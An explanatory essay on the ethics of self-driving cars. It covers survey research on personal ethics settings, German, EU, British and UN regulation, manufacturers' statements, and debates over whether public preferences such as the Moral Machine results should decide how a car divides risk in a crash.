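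Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller objected to personal settings in *Autonomous Cars: In Favor of a Mandatory Ethics Setting* (2017), using the reasoning behind the table above. Someone might choose the middle setting if everyone else did, but she can't count on that, and if the others choose self-protection, she takes on extra risk while they benefit. So everyone chooses self-protection, and all are worse off than if they had chosen the middle setting. Gogoll and Müller concluded that the state should impose a single setting that minimises harm, and that people have a selfish reason to want this.

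Their prediction depends on how many people would choose self-protection. In *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues (2022) put the choice to 186 people in Britain and 346 in Japan. They told participants to assume that in ten years driverless cars would cost the same as ordinary ones and be much safer. Participants picked the setting they would buy, then picked again while imagining a young relative who would often ride in the car, and once more while imagining one who would often be a pedestrian.

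| Choice | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Save the most people | 45.7% | 24.6% |
| Save the pedestrians | 23.4% | 56.9% |
| Save the occupants | 23.4% | 15.6% |
| Save the occupants, with a young relative often in the car | 57% | 40.2% |
| Save the pedestrians, with a young relative often on foot | 50% | 74.3% |

In the first three rows, most people in both countries chose a setting that could kill them, which Gogoll and Müller's argument does not predict. The fourth row, with a child in the back, supports the argument better, because self-protection was the most common choice in Britain. Many buyers have children who ride in the back, so the dilemma could arise from concern for family even among people who would accept a risk to themselves.

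Takaguchi and colleagues also asked people how likely they were to buy a driverless car. Before reading about the possible settings, 74% of British and 82% of Japanese participants said they were likely to buy one. If every car had to have the same setting, these figures fell to at most 47% in Britain, for a setting that saves the occupants, and 60% in Japan, for one that saves pedestrians. They conclude that offering a choice of settings would sell the most cars and so probably save the most lives.

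Part of the drop may have come instead from the descriptions of whom each setting would save in a collision. Participants read these only after giving their first answer, and the descriptions could put people off driverless cars altogether. Another figure from the survey avoids this problem because it uses only answers given after the descriptions. About 77% of British participants and 79% of Japanese ones would buy a car with at least one of the three compulsory settings, and they would presumably buy it if they could choose that setting themselves. But a compulsory setting also controls everyone else's car. Someone who would buy a pedestrian-saving car because all the others must save pedestrians too might not buy one if many other cars put their occupants first.

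Participants also chose between cars at different prices. The fitted model implies that the average British participant would want a discount of about £3,170 to accept a car that saves its occupants instead of one that saves the most people, and £10,700 to accept one that saves pedestrians. The average Japanese participant would pay about £4,180 extra for the pedestrian-saving car. The £10,700 figure is less reliable than it looks because the cars in the survey cost between £15,000 and £23,000, so no participant was offered a discount larger than £8,000.

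The number of buyers could matter more than the setting, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose human drivers alone would cause 100 deaths, and each driverless car causes 90% fewer than the car it replaces. If 74% of people switch, human driving causes 26 deaths and driverless cars cause 7.4, for a total of about 33. If only 47% switch, the total is about 58. Even if owners could choose the setting, and so many chose to protect themselves that driverless cars killed 50% more people, the total with 74% switching would rise only to about 37.

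Gogoll and Müller leave this out because they take the number of driverless cars as given. The calculation depends on people acting in ten years' time as they told a survey they would. It also matters less once driverless cars have replaced most others, and Takaguchi and colleagues suggest that a government could allow a choice of settings at first and require a single setting later.

### Attitudes in 2026

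Surveys from 2026 suggest that many people do not want to ride in a driverless car. In November, YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* compared national attitudes. Britons were the most uncomfortable about riding in one, and their greatest fear was job losses, according to Jervis (2026), in *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars*. Most Londoners are uncomfortable too, although YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* reports that they tend to expect such cars to become as safe as human-driven ones one day.

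In February 2026, 71% of Americans surveyed by the Pew Research Center said they would be not too comfortable or not at all comfortable riding in a driverless car, and only 7% said they would be very or extremely comfortable (*5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*, 2026). Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro report in *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that 57% of adults across 29 countries surveyed in 2024 were uncomfortable with the idea. People in Japan and South Korea were more comfortable than most, but differences between countries accounted for only about 5% to 7% of the variation in people's attitudes to driverless cars, robotic surgery and jobs lost to AI.

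Moral dilemmas do not seem to be the main reason for the reluctance. In a British survey reported in GB News' *Motorists back away from self-driving cars*, nearly a quarter of opponents gave safety as their biggest concern, 18% technical failures and 17% the lack of human control. Ethical dilemmas in emergencies came sixth, with 10%. These worries overlap, since someone who fears losing control may be thinking of the moment when the car must choose. A survey of more than 5,000 people in six European countries for the carmaker Xpeng combined the two in one question, and 53% had little or no trust in AI "taking over driving or making emergency decisions", according to Auto Express' *Only 13% of Europeans would get in a self-driving car, survey finds*.

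Private buyers may also matter less than the 2015 studies assumed. Mercedes-Benz and BMW had German approval for cars that drive themselves in some conditions while a person stays ready to take over. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a paper by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), reports that both companies announced in early 2026 that they would drop the feature because it was expensive and few customers wanted it. Driverless vehicles are mostly taxis and buses, whose passengers do not choose the software. A taxi company has a commercial reason to protect its passengers, but it also needs permission to operate in cities full of pedestrians. Nobody has repeated Bonnefon and colleagues' studies on a large scale with people deciding which taxi to call.

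### What German law requires and forbids

Germany was the first country to write official rules on whom a self-driving car may hit. In 2016 its transport minister appointed fourteen experts, including philosophers, lawyers, a Catholic bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. Their report (Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, 2017) contains 20 rules, which have no legal force, though later laws follow several of them closely.

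Rule 7 requires a car to accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to a person. The commission admitted that even this rule can go wrong, because a car that hits a road tanker to avoid a person might cause an oil spill that injures many more. It adopted the rule anyway because the rule is feasible and should reduce harm in most cases.

In choices between people, Rule 9 strictly prohibits any distinction by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also prohibits "offsetting" victims against one another, but says that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. These last two statements seem to contradict each other, and the commission's explanation depends on when the decision is made.

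Suppose three people are on a crossing, two in one half and one in the other, and nobody knows in advance who will be alone. A car that always hits the smaller group gives each person a one-third chance of dying, while a car that tosses a coin gives each a one-half chance. All three would agree to the first car beforehand, including the person it eventually kills. The commission compared such programming to compulsory vaccination, which lowers everyone's risk but harms a few people nobody can identify in advance. The justification holds only if the rule reduces everyone's risk equally. A cyclist who nearly always rides alone would usually be in the smaller group, so the coin toss would be safer for her.

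The commission refused to let a car sacrifice one person to save several once the potential victims were identifiable. It followed a 2006 judgment in which Germany's constitutional court struck down a law that allowed the air force to shoot down hijacked airliners. The court reasoned that killing the innocent people on board would treat them as mere means of saving others. The commission thought a car might reasonably kill as few people as possible if all of them were already in imminent danger, but its members could not agree and called for more research.

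These rules make the child's age irrelevant in the brake-failure case, but they don't settle whether the car should swerve. If only the two adults in the car's lane count as already in danger, swerving would sacrifice a child who was safe. If everyone on the crossing counts as in danger, the rules may permit the car to swerve to save the larger number.

The commission was no clearer about passengers. It held that nobody has a duty to die for others merely because they are using a car, but also that people who help create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who don't. These principles conflict in Millar's tunnel, where the first protects the passenger and the second protects the child. The commission discussed a similar case, with children playing on a mountain road. Like Millar, it worried that a programmer would be deciding about someone else's death, but it did not propose a knob. Christoph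 Lütge, one of its members, said in the Technical University of Munich's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving* that "Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies".

Parliament turned part of the guidance into law in 2021. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), a bill to amend the road traffic act, covers vehicles that drive without a driver in an approved area. Their accident-avoidance system must aim to prevent and reduce harm. If it can only choose between different kinds of harm, it must give the highest priority to human life. If it cannot avoid endangering one life or another, it must not weigh those lives by personal characteristics.

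The next table compares the nine preferences from the Moral Machine with the commission's rules and the act.

| Preference | Commission, 2017 | Road traffic act, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | Required | Required |
| More lives over fewer | Disputed | Not mentioned |
| Younger over older | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Women over men | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Fit over large | Forbidden | Forbidden |
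| Higher status over lower | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Legal crossers over jaywalkers | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Pedestrians over passengers | Partly required | Not mentioned |
| Staying on course over swerving | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Neither text mentions social status, but both rule out using personal features in general. It is less clear whether crossing on red counts as a personal feature. It is something a person did, so a car could probably take it into account, as it would under the Munich planner's responsibility principle.

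German law therefore requires one of the three strongest preferences in the Moral Machine data, forbids another and leaves the third open. Its ban on considering age conflicts with visitors' forced choices between victims, but agrees with what most of Bigman and Gray's respondents wanted once they could choose equal treatment. The law also forbids considering gender and status, which almost all of those respondents rejected too.

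Under the act, the manufacturer must also formally declare that the vehicle meets the requirements, and the owner must store data whenever the vehicle has an accident or a near-accident or swerves unexpectedly. These records would help an investigator reconstruct a crash, but they would not directly show how the software had compared the possible victims.

### Europe, Britain and the United Nations

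An expert group for the European Commission, chaired by Bonnefon, published 20 recommendations on the ethics of connected and automated vehicles in 2020. The group thought regulators might be unable to prescribe exactly what a car does in an unavoidable crash, and recommended instead judging how the car distributes risk in all its driving, which is what risk-based planners try to control. It also wanted cars to help correct existing inequalities, for instance by staying farther from cyclists, who are more likely to die in a collision. In the two-path example, this would justify a k above 1.

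Like the German act, the European Union's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, Regulation 2022/1426, ban weighing lives by personal characteristics. They also forbid a car from prioritising its occupants over people outside it. This rules out the car that Bonnefon and colleagues' participants most wanted to buy, and half the ethical knob's range. An owner could still choose between treating everyone alike and putting other people first. The wording does not settle whether five pedestrians should outweigh one passenger.

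These rules apply to few vehicles so far. As of May 2026, EU approval for driverless vehicles covered only small series of up to 1,500 vehicles, according to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages. The European Commission set this limit partly because it expected few vehicles to be available. In Germany, driverless vehicles also need a permit for the area where they operate.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to publish a statement of safety principles, which must aim for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and to make British roads safer overall. The act does not rank victims. Both aims concern the amount of harm, so a car could meet them while shifting some risk from passengers to cyclists. Ministers could add a principle about fairness between road users, because the two aims are only a minimum.

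The first worldwide rules followed on 24 June 2026, when a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted a regulation for driverless systems. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) explains that manufacturers must run a safety management system and present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that they must also monitor their vehicles in service. It lists China, the EU, Japan, Britain and the United States among the regulation's supporters and gives late July as the expected date for it to take effect. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, the international motoring federation, called the rules the beginning of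 an evolving framework, not a definitive validation of the technology.

A safety case could include evidence on how a car divides risk between its passengers and everyone else. Whether regulators will ask for this evidence depends on what they come to consider unreasonable. An obvious test case would be a car that is far safer than a human driver for everyone, but safest for its passengers.

None of these laws forces anyone to give up driving. The German commission argued that greater safety alone could not justify making driverless cars mandatory, because people should be free not to use a technology. As long as governments accept this, how many lives driverless cars save will depend on whether people choose to use them.

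### What manufacturers say

Carmakers can attract bad publicity by saying whom their cars should save. In October 2016 Christoph von Hugo, a Mercedes-Benz manager responsible for driver-assistance and safety systems, told *Car and Driver* that if a car could be sure of saving one person, it should save the one inside. Newspapers reported that Mercedes cars would kill pedestrians to protect their owners. Daimler, the parent company, replied that the magazine had misquoted him. It said it had made no decision in favour of passengers, and that neither programmers nor automated systems were entitled to weigh human lives.

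According to the magazine, von Hugo argued partly from uncertainty. A car can locate its own passengers and predict fairly well what will happen to them, but if it swerves it may hit people it has not detected. That could be a sound reason to stay in the lane even if the car is programmed to give everyone's life equal weight. It becomes favouritism only if the car still protects its passengers when it can predict the outcomes for both sides equally well. Daimler avoided this distinction in its reply. Even software that never compares lives must choose a path, and Daimler did not say which path its cars would take.

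Other companies say that the choice hardly ever arises. Andrew Chatham, an engineer on the Google project that became Waymo, told the *Guardian* in 2016 that its cars had never had to pick between two victims. If one did, he said, it had probably made a mistake a few seconds earlier, and the answer would almost always be to brake hard. In Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (2026), David Twohig, who has also worked for Waymo, calls the trolley problem a myth because a self-driving car should in theory never face an accident it cannot prevent.

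Chatham's answer matches Meder and colleagues' finding that the public prefers an emergency stop. Twohig's stronger claim is hard to accept. The German commission also wanted designers to keep dilemmas from arising, but it concluded that cars could not avoid every accident in traffic they share with human drivers. That conclusion doesn't settle whether such cases are common enough to matter morally. Even a car that never faces a dilemma must decide how much room to leave a cyclist.

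Manufacturers have good reason not to publish moral weights. A company that announced a k of 0.8 would give injured cyclists' lawyers evidence that it had valued the cyclist less than its customer, and under the EU rules it would be admitting that it had violated its approval. The German commission offered some reassurance about ordinary accidents by comparing driving software to airbags. If an airbag inflates wrongly and kills somebody, the death is wrongful, but the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything one could reasonably expect to make the airbag safe.

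Waymo does publish crash statistics. In 2025 its researchers compared 56.7 million miles of driverless trips with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. They reported 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists. Separate figures let outsiders see how much each group has benefited from the change of driver. The statistics do not show whether different software could have shifted some of the remaining risk from cyclists to passengers, or whether anyone at the company decided against doing so.

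## Should public preferences decide what the machine does?

German law forbids cars to consider a victim's age, although visitors to the Moral Machine strongly preferred to spare the young. Whether the law should change depends on how much authority such preferences deserve. In *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) argue that cars should not simply follow public opinion, but that lawmakers should not ignore it either.

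### Why preferences might count

Savulescu and colleagues' main argument for listening to the public is about legitimacy. In a democracy, people help make the laws they live under, usually by electing legislators. A law can be legitimate even if most people dislike it. But Savulescu and colleagues argue that a government still choosing between policies has some reason to prefer one that matches what people want, though other reasons may outweigh this one.

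A regulator also has a practical reason to find out what people think, even if she is sure they are wrong. People may refuse to buy cars whose behaviour they find immoral, or press politicians to ban them, and then the cars will save fewer lives.

The remaining argument is that experts disagree too. Suppose a trolley will kill five people unless somebody diverts it towards one. Utilitarians, who judge acts by the total well-being they produce, would divert it, but some deontologists, who hold that certain acts are wrong whatever good they do, would not. A strict egalitarian would toss a coin to give all six people an equal chance of surviving. A regulator who followed moral theory instead of public preferences would have to pick a theory, and Savulescu and colleagues fear that officials would pick whichever one suited the views they already held.

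### Rule, input or warning

Public preferences could play three roles. They could be binding, so that the car does whatever most people prefer. They could be one input that lawmakers weigh against moral principles and expert advice. Or lawmakers could use them only as a warning that a rule they favour will meet resistance. The practical argument supports only the third role. The argument from legitimacy supports treating preferences as an input, and would support a binding rule only if nothing could outweigh what people want.

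Noothigattu and colleagues' voting system comes closest to making public preferences binding, although they would use it only where engineering and the law do not settle the choice. Cecchini and colleagues describe a "hybrid" method that combines ordinary people's intuitions with expert judgement, an approach several scholars favour.

"The Moral Machine experiment" gives public preferences two roles, both weaker than deciding what the machine does. Awad and colleagues offer the three strongest preferences as building blocks for discussion, "even if they are not ultimately endorsed by policymakers", and they warn that people may reject cars whose ethics they dislike. According to Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, co-author Jean-François Bonnefon has since explained that the team asked about social status to show the limits of using such experiments to guide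 policy.

The strength of a preference is a doubtful test even for choosing which topics to discuss. Savulescu and colleagues point out that in the Eastern cluster of countries, the preference for people who cross legally was stronger than the preference for the young. In the Southern cluster, the preference for people of high status was nearly as strong as the preference for the young. Some preferences, such as a wish to save members of one's own ethnic group, should have no influence however strong they are.

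### Popular does not mean right

The philosopher John Harris called the Moral Machine work "useless" and the idea of letting such preferences decide who dies "outrageous in the extreme". A survey shows what people think is right, but they may be mistaken. Keeling (2017), in *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, objects to an argument by Sütfeld and colleagues that seems open to this criticism. They had argued that because human moral judgements depend on context, manufacturers have good reason to make cars follow those judgements. The argument needs a further reason for deferring to people, because a fact about how people judge doesn't by itself establish what manufacturers should do.

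Savulescu and colleagues reply that moral theories depend on intuitions too. Philosophers test a theory partly by asking whether it gives acceptable answers in particular cases, such as the surgeon who could kill one patient to save five. They rely on their own intuitions, which also shift with the wording of a question. Ignoring everyone else's intuitions would replace the tyranny of the majority with "the tyranny of the unusual few". Savulescu and colleagues treat a widely shared intuition as evidence about what is right unless somebody traces it to prejudice or error, and they give it more weight if people in different cultures share it.

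Agreement across cultures is good evidence that a moral view is correct only if the cultures don't share a bias. Nearly everyone prefers to save humans over animals, but Savulescu and colleagues accept that future generations may see this as a prejudice. The argument from legitimacy avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the public being right. A town can legitimately vote for a lower speed limit without proving that the limit is morally correct.

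### Prejudiced preferences

Visitors to the Moral Machine preferred to spare executives over homeless people, and few people would defend a car that did the same. One reply is that much of this preference came from how the question was asked. Hölzer notes that the share of Bigman and Gray's respondents who would save people of high status fell from 79.7% to 12.7% when they could choose equal treatment instead.

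Better questions will not remove every prejudice. The site never asked about ethnicity or religion, and smaller trolley studies have found that many people favour compatriots over foreigners, while some discriminate by race, class or disability. Large majorities once believed women should be subordinate to men, and Savulescu and colleagues think moral progress may have come from reasoning against such common intuitions. Feffer and colleagues showed that averaging and voting can also leave minorities with little influence. These are strong objections to making public preferences binding, but much weaker objections to using them as an input, provided somebody has the authority to reject the bad ones.

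### Are dilemmas too rare to matter?

Other critics object to the dilemmas that the surveys ask about. *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas*, an article in *Perspectives on Psychological Science*, argues that they are too contrived to be useful in practice and should not inform engineering or policy. Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* adds that the dilemmas give a false picture of how a car decides. A car is more likely to use a mathematical model in which it chooses one action after another without knowing exactly what is around it.

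Some researchers who use dilemmas partly agree. Frank and colleagues write that their own dilemmas largely exaggerate the everyday moral decisions cars will face. They suggest studying more ordinary questions, such as how aggressively a car may drive in heavy traffic, or whether it may hurry when a passenger is seriously ill.

De Freitas, Censi and colleagues, in *From driverless dilemmas to more practical commonsense tests for automated vehicles*, propose testing cars on everyday driving instead of dilemmas. When people pass a driving test, the authorities presume they have enough common sense to behave ethically in situations the test did not cover. De Freitas and colleagues argue that self-driving cars probably should not get the same benefit of the doubt, so their common sense has to be tested directly. Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *Driverless dilemmas* lists the qualities they look for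 in a car, which should be safe, predictable, reasonable, uniform, comfortable and explainable. Such tests would still need moral judgements. Engineers can measure how much room a car leaves a cyclist, but someone has to decide how much is reasonable, and the public could help with that.

The surveys may also mislead the people who take them. Tolmeijer and colleagues argue that dilemmas and news reports of crashes give people a false idea of what self-driving cars can do and what their makers still have to solve. They cite a study in which potential buyers considered ethical dilemmas the most important issue, but the British opponents in the survey described earlier ranked dilemmas only sixth among their worries. *Public anticipations of self-driving vehicles in the UK and US* analyses free-text answers from 4,860 people in Britain and 1,890 in the United States. They wrote mostly about safety,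 and more often about their concerns than their hopes.

Tolmeijer and colleagues' own experiment is good evidence that people's stated willingness to use self-driving cars depends on what they have just read. Participants read six short descriptions of self-driving cars and said how likely they were to use each one. The first two were neutral, the next two stressed crashes, and the last two stressed benefits and compared the cars' crashes with those of human drivers. On a scale from 0 to 1, average willingness was about 0.56 for the first pair, 0.43 for the second and 0.69 for the third, although all six described real cars that performed comparably. The experiment doesn't show that dilemmas mislead people, because all the participants had answered the same eight dilemmas beforehand.

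The best reply to the objection that fatal dilemmas are rare is that cars divide risk between people all the time, as in Shariff's example of the bicycle lane. The objection therefore applies to asking the public about fatal dilemmas, but not to asking about everyday risks. Tolmeijer and colleagues suggest asking what a car must never do, because people will probably never agree on the best action. Legislators could use such answers more easily than a ranking of victims, since laws are often prohibitions.

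### Collective reflective equilibrium

If lawmakers use public preferences as an input, they need a procedure for deciding which ones to use. Savulescu and colleagues adapt one from the philosopher John Rawls, who in 1951 described a method for reaching justified moral views. In the later version of this method, called reflective equilibrium, a person compares her judgements about particular cases with her general principles and revises both until they fit together.

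Collective reflective equilibrium in practice, or CREP, starts with the public's judgements instead of one person's. In the first stage, researchers screen the survey data. They discard answers that depend on wording, the order of questions or a passing mood, and check that respondents understood the question, had time to think, and represent the population. Where possible, they compare what people say with what they do, because the two can differ widely. In surveys, fewer than 45% of pregnant women say they would end the pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, but more than 90% of women who receive the diagnosis end the pregnancy.

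In the second stage, a group that may include policymakers, ethicists, lawyers, scientists and ordinary citizens compares the surviving preferences with the main moral theories. Unlike Rawls's method, CREP does not revise the theories, because its purpose is to choose a policy, not to settle moral philosophy. Each theory that supports a preference strengthens the case for it, because more people can then accept the resulting policy for their own reasons. The group rejects any preference that is wrong under most reasonable theories, however popular it is.

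Savulescu and colleagues apply three theories to the Moral Machine's data. One is the Kantian view that human dignity forbids trading one person's rights for another's benefit, which they represent with the German commission's ban on distinctions based on personal features. Another is Rawls's contractualism, which asks what people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing which of those involved they would be. Their table also includes disability, which the Moral Machine did not test.

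| Preference | Kantian | Utilitarian | Contractualist | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More lives over fewer | Against, if strict | For | For | Use it |
| Younger over older | Against | For | For, if the gap is large | Deliberate further |
| Women over men | Against | Against | Against | Reject it |
| Non-disabled over disabled | Against | Depends on well-being | Perhaps, if very severe | Deliberate further |

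The preference for sparing the young is the hardest to assess of the Moral Machine's three strong preferences. Savulescu and colleagues accept it as robust in the first stage because every demographic group shared it, people gave similar answers whether the dilemmas were shown in pictures or text, and doctors already consider age in some transplant decisions. Bigman and Gray's results cast doubt on this, since most of their respondents chose to treat children and elderly people equally when that was an option.

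In the second stage, utilitarians favour the young because they have more years left to live. Contractualists might agree, but Savulescu and colleagues cite a study in which people behind a veil of ignorance chose which of two infants to save. Participants usually saved the infant who would live longer when the difference was large, but tended to prefer a coin toss when it was small, such as 40 years against 41.

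A calculation shows why the size of the age gap might matter. Suppose you are equally likely to be either of two people in danger, and whoever survives will live to 90. If they are 10 and 20 years old, always saving the younger gives you 40 more years on average (half of 80), while a coin toss gives you 37.5. You might be willing to give up 2.5 years for an equal chance of survival. If they are 10 and 80, the coin toss gives you only 22.5, so an equal chance would mean giving up 17.5 years.

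Savulescu and colleagues therefore suggest that a car might save a 10-year-old over an 80-year-old but toss a coin between a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old. They leave the matter to further deliberation. The evidence for their suggestion is thin because the study compared infants with different life expectancies, not people of different ages.

In a 2025 book that Hölzer reviews, Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair extend the same method and reach a different answer. They start from Bigman and Gray's data, in which 61.1% of respondents preferred to treat all ages equally, and agree that moral theories conflict. They then add human rights as a tie-breaker. Because the right to equality includes a ban on age discrimination in most jurisdictions, they conclude that a car should ignore age.

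The two results differ because the procedure was given different inputs, so whoever chooses the survey and the theories has a lot of influence over the outcome. Hölzer also doubts that human rights are an independent tie-breaker, since the ban on discrimination may just repeat one side of the moral argument. CREP works best at eliminating preferences that no theory supports. Savulescu and colleagues admit that they have no ready method for cases like age, where a popular preference agrees with some theories and conflicts with others.

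Even the preference for saving more lives is not quite settled. Paulo and Kirchmair report that 81.6% of Bigman and Gray's respondents kept this preference when they could choose equal treatment instead. Hölzer thinks Paulo and Kirchmair misread the data from the second study, and that 81.6% chose equal treatment. Other evidence still supports the preference for saving more lives. In the study with the infants, 107 of 109 participants would save five lives rather than toss a coin between saving five and saving one.

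### When the car crosses a border

If preferences differ between countries, a car might have to change its behaviour at the border. *The Relativistic Car* (Pölzler, 2021) describes a car with failed brakes that must kill either a boy crossing against the signal or an adult crossing with it. Moral universalists believe one answer is true for everyone, while moral relativists, in the version Pölzler considers, believe the right answer depends on what most people in a society believe. A relativist's car would follow the majority view in the society where it is driving, wherever its manufacturer is, because the people there bear the consequences. If it drove from Russia (in the Moral Machine's Western cluster) into China (in the Eastern cluster), it would give less weight to sparing the boy.

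The change would be smaller than this may suggest. In all 130 countries Awad and colleagues compared, visitors spared the younger group in roughly 70% to 80% of age dilemmas, so a car that followed local opinion would probably spare the younger of two otherwise similar groups on both sides of the border. The border matters when age conflicts with something else, as in Pölzler's example. Worldwide, the preference for sparing the young is stronger than the preference for sparing people who cross legally, but in the East it is weaker, so the car might spare the boy in Russia and the adult in China.

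Universalists must say that if two societies disagree about this case, at least one is wrong. They must also show which one without counting opinions, which revives the disagreement between moral theories. Pölzler warns of moral colonialism if the few countries that make most of the cars choose one answer for everyone else. People who resent this may reject the cars and miss out on the benefits.

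Relativists avoid that problem but have to define a society. If Bavaria or South Carolina counts as one, the car may need hundreds of settings. They also have to say how large a majority must be, and whether gut reactions count or only considered beliefs. The most serious difficulty is that if most people in a society want cars to spare white people first, a simple relativist must say that cars there ought to do so. Pölzler finds it more plausible to let societies differ only within limits that apply everywhere, such as a ban on favouring people by race or sex.

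A car whose ethics followed public opinion would also be easier to abuse. Udo Di Fabio, who led the German ethics commission, worried that China might program cars to spare people with high social-credit scores. If the software changed with every shift in opinion, illegitimate changes would be harder to notice, and a government could bias the surveys that guide the software.

Pölzler does not endorse the relativistic car and considers the dispute between universalists and relativists unresolved. Carmakers do not need to wait for an answer, because universalists can also accept a car that changes its moral rules at the border. They may think a neighbouring country has made a moral mistake and still believe its citizens have the right to write their own traffic laws. Cars will have to obey local law in any case, so the dispute matters most where the law does not specify what a car should do.

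### Asking people after they have talked

Surveys mostly record people's first answers. In public deliberation, a small group learns about a subject, questions experts and discusses it before giving an opinion. This resembles the considered judgement Rawls wanted. Savulescu and colleagues include citizens' juries and assemblies in CREP where feasible.

Several such exercises have dealt with automated driving. Stilgoe, who helped to design one of them, reports that in late 2018 about 30 people in each of five British towns and cities met over three days to hear about self-driving cars and talk to experts. *Engaging citizens in driverless mobility* (Chng, Kong and colleagues, 2021) describes dialogues with 945 people in 15 cities across North America, Europe and Asia. Participants preferred driverless public transport to other uses, and in every city they trusted national governments most to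 lead its introduction.

The most detailed recent example is the Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026). The department wanted to know what people understood by a "careful and competent" human driver, the benchmark in British law. Researchers held six workshops with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk, separating drivers from non-drivers. The share who considered the standard reasonable rose from 37.9% before the workshops to 72.6% afterwards, mainly because fewer people were unsure.

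Participants expressed views that a survey about whom a car should spare could not have revealed. They described good driving in terms of behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and being considerate, and seldom mentioned casualty figures. Urban drivers said a car must manage moral decisions, but they listed this alongside other requirements, such as coping with potholes. Participants wanted the government to set the standard and independent bodies to check it, and they distrusted evidence from manufacturers.

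Discussion can also lead people towards the organisers' view. Many participants accepted the standard only after facilitators showed them a graph that placed a careful and competent driver well above the average one. Support may therefore have risen because people now understood an unclear phrase, rather than because they had weighed arguments and changed their minds. No comparison group received the explanation without the discussion. In *Rejecting acceptance*, Stilgoe and Cohen (2021) criticise a common model of public engagement in which organisers expect people to accept the technology once they know more about it. They say this treats people as future users instead of citizens who may want something else.

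A citizens' jury can show whether people still hold a view after an hour of argument, which a survey cannot, but it is too small to show how many people in a country hold that view. Lawmakers could use a jury to work out which questions matter, then a large survey to measure how far others agree. The British researchers similarly recommend testing the behaviours that participants named on a larger, representative sample, to find out which ones matter most to the public.
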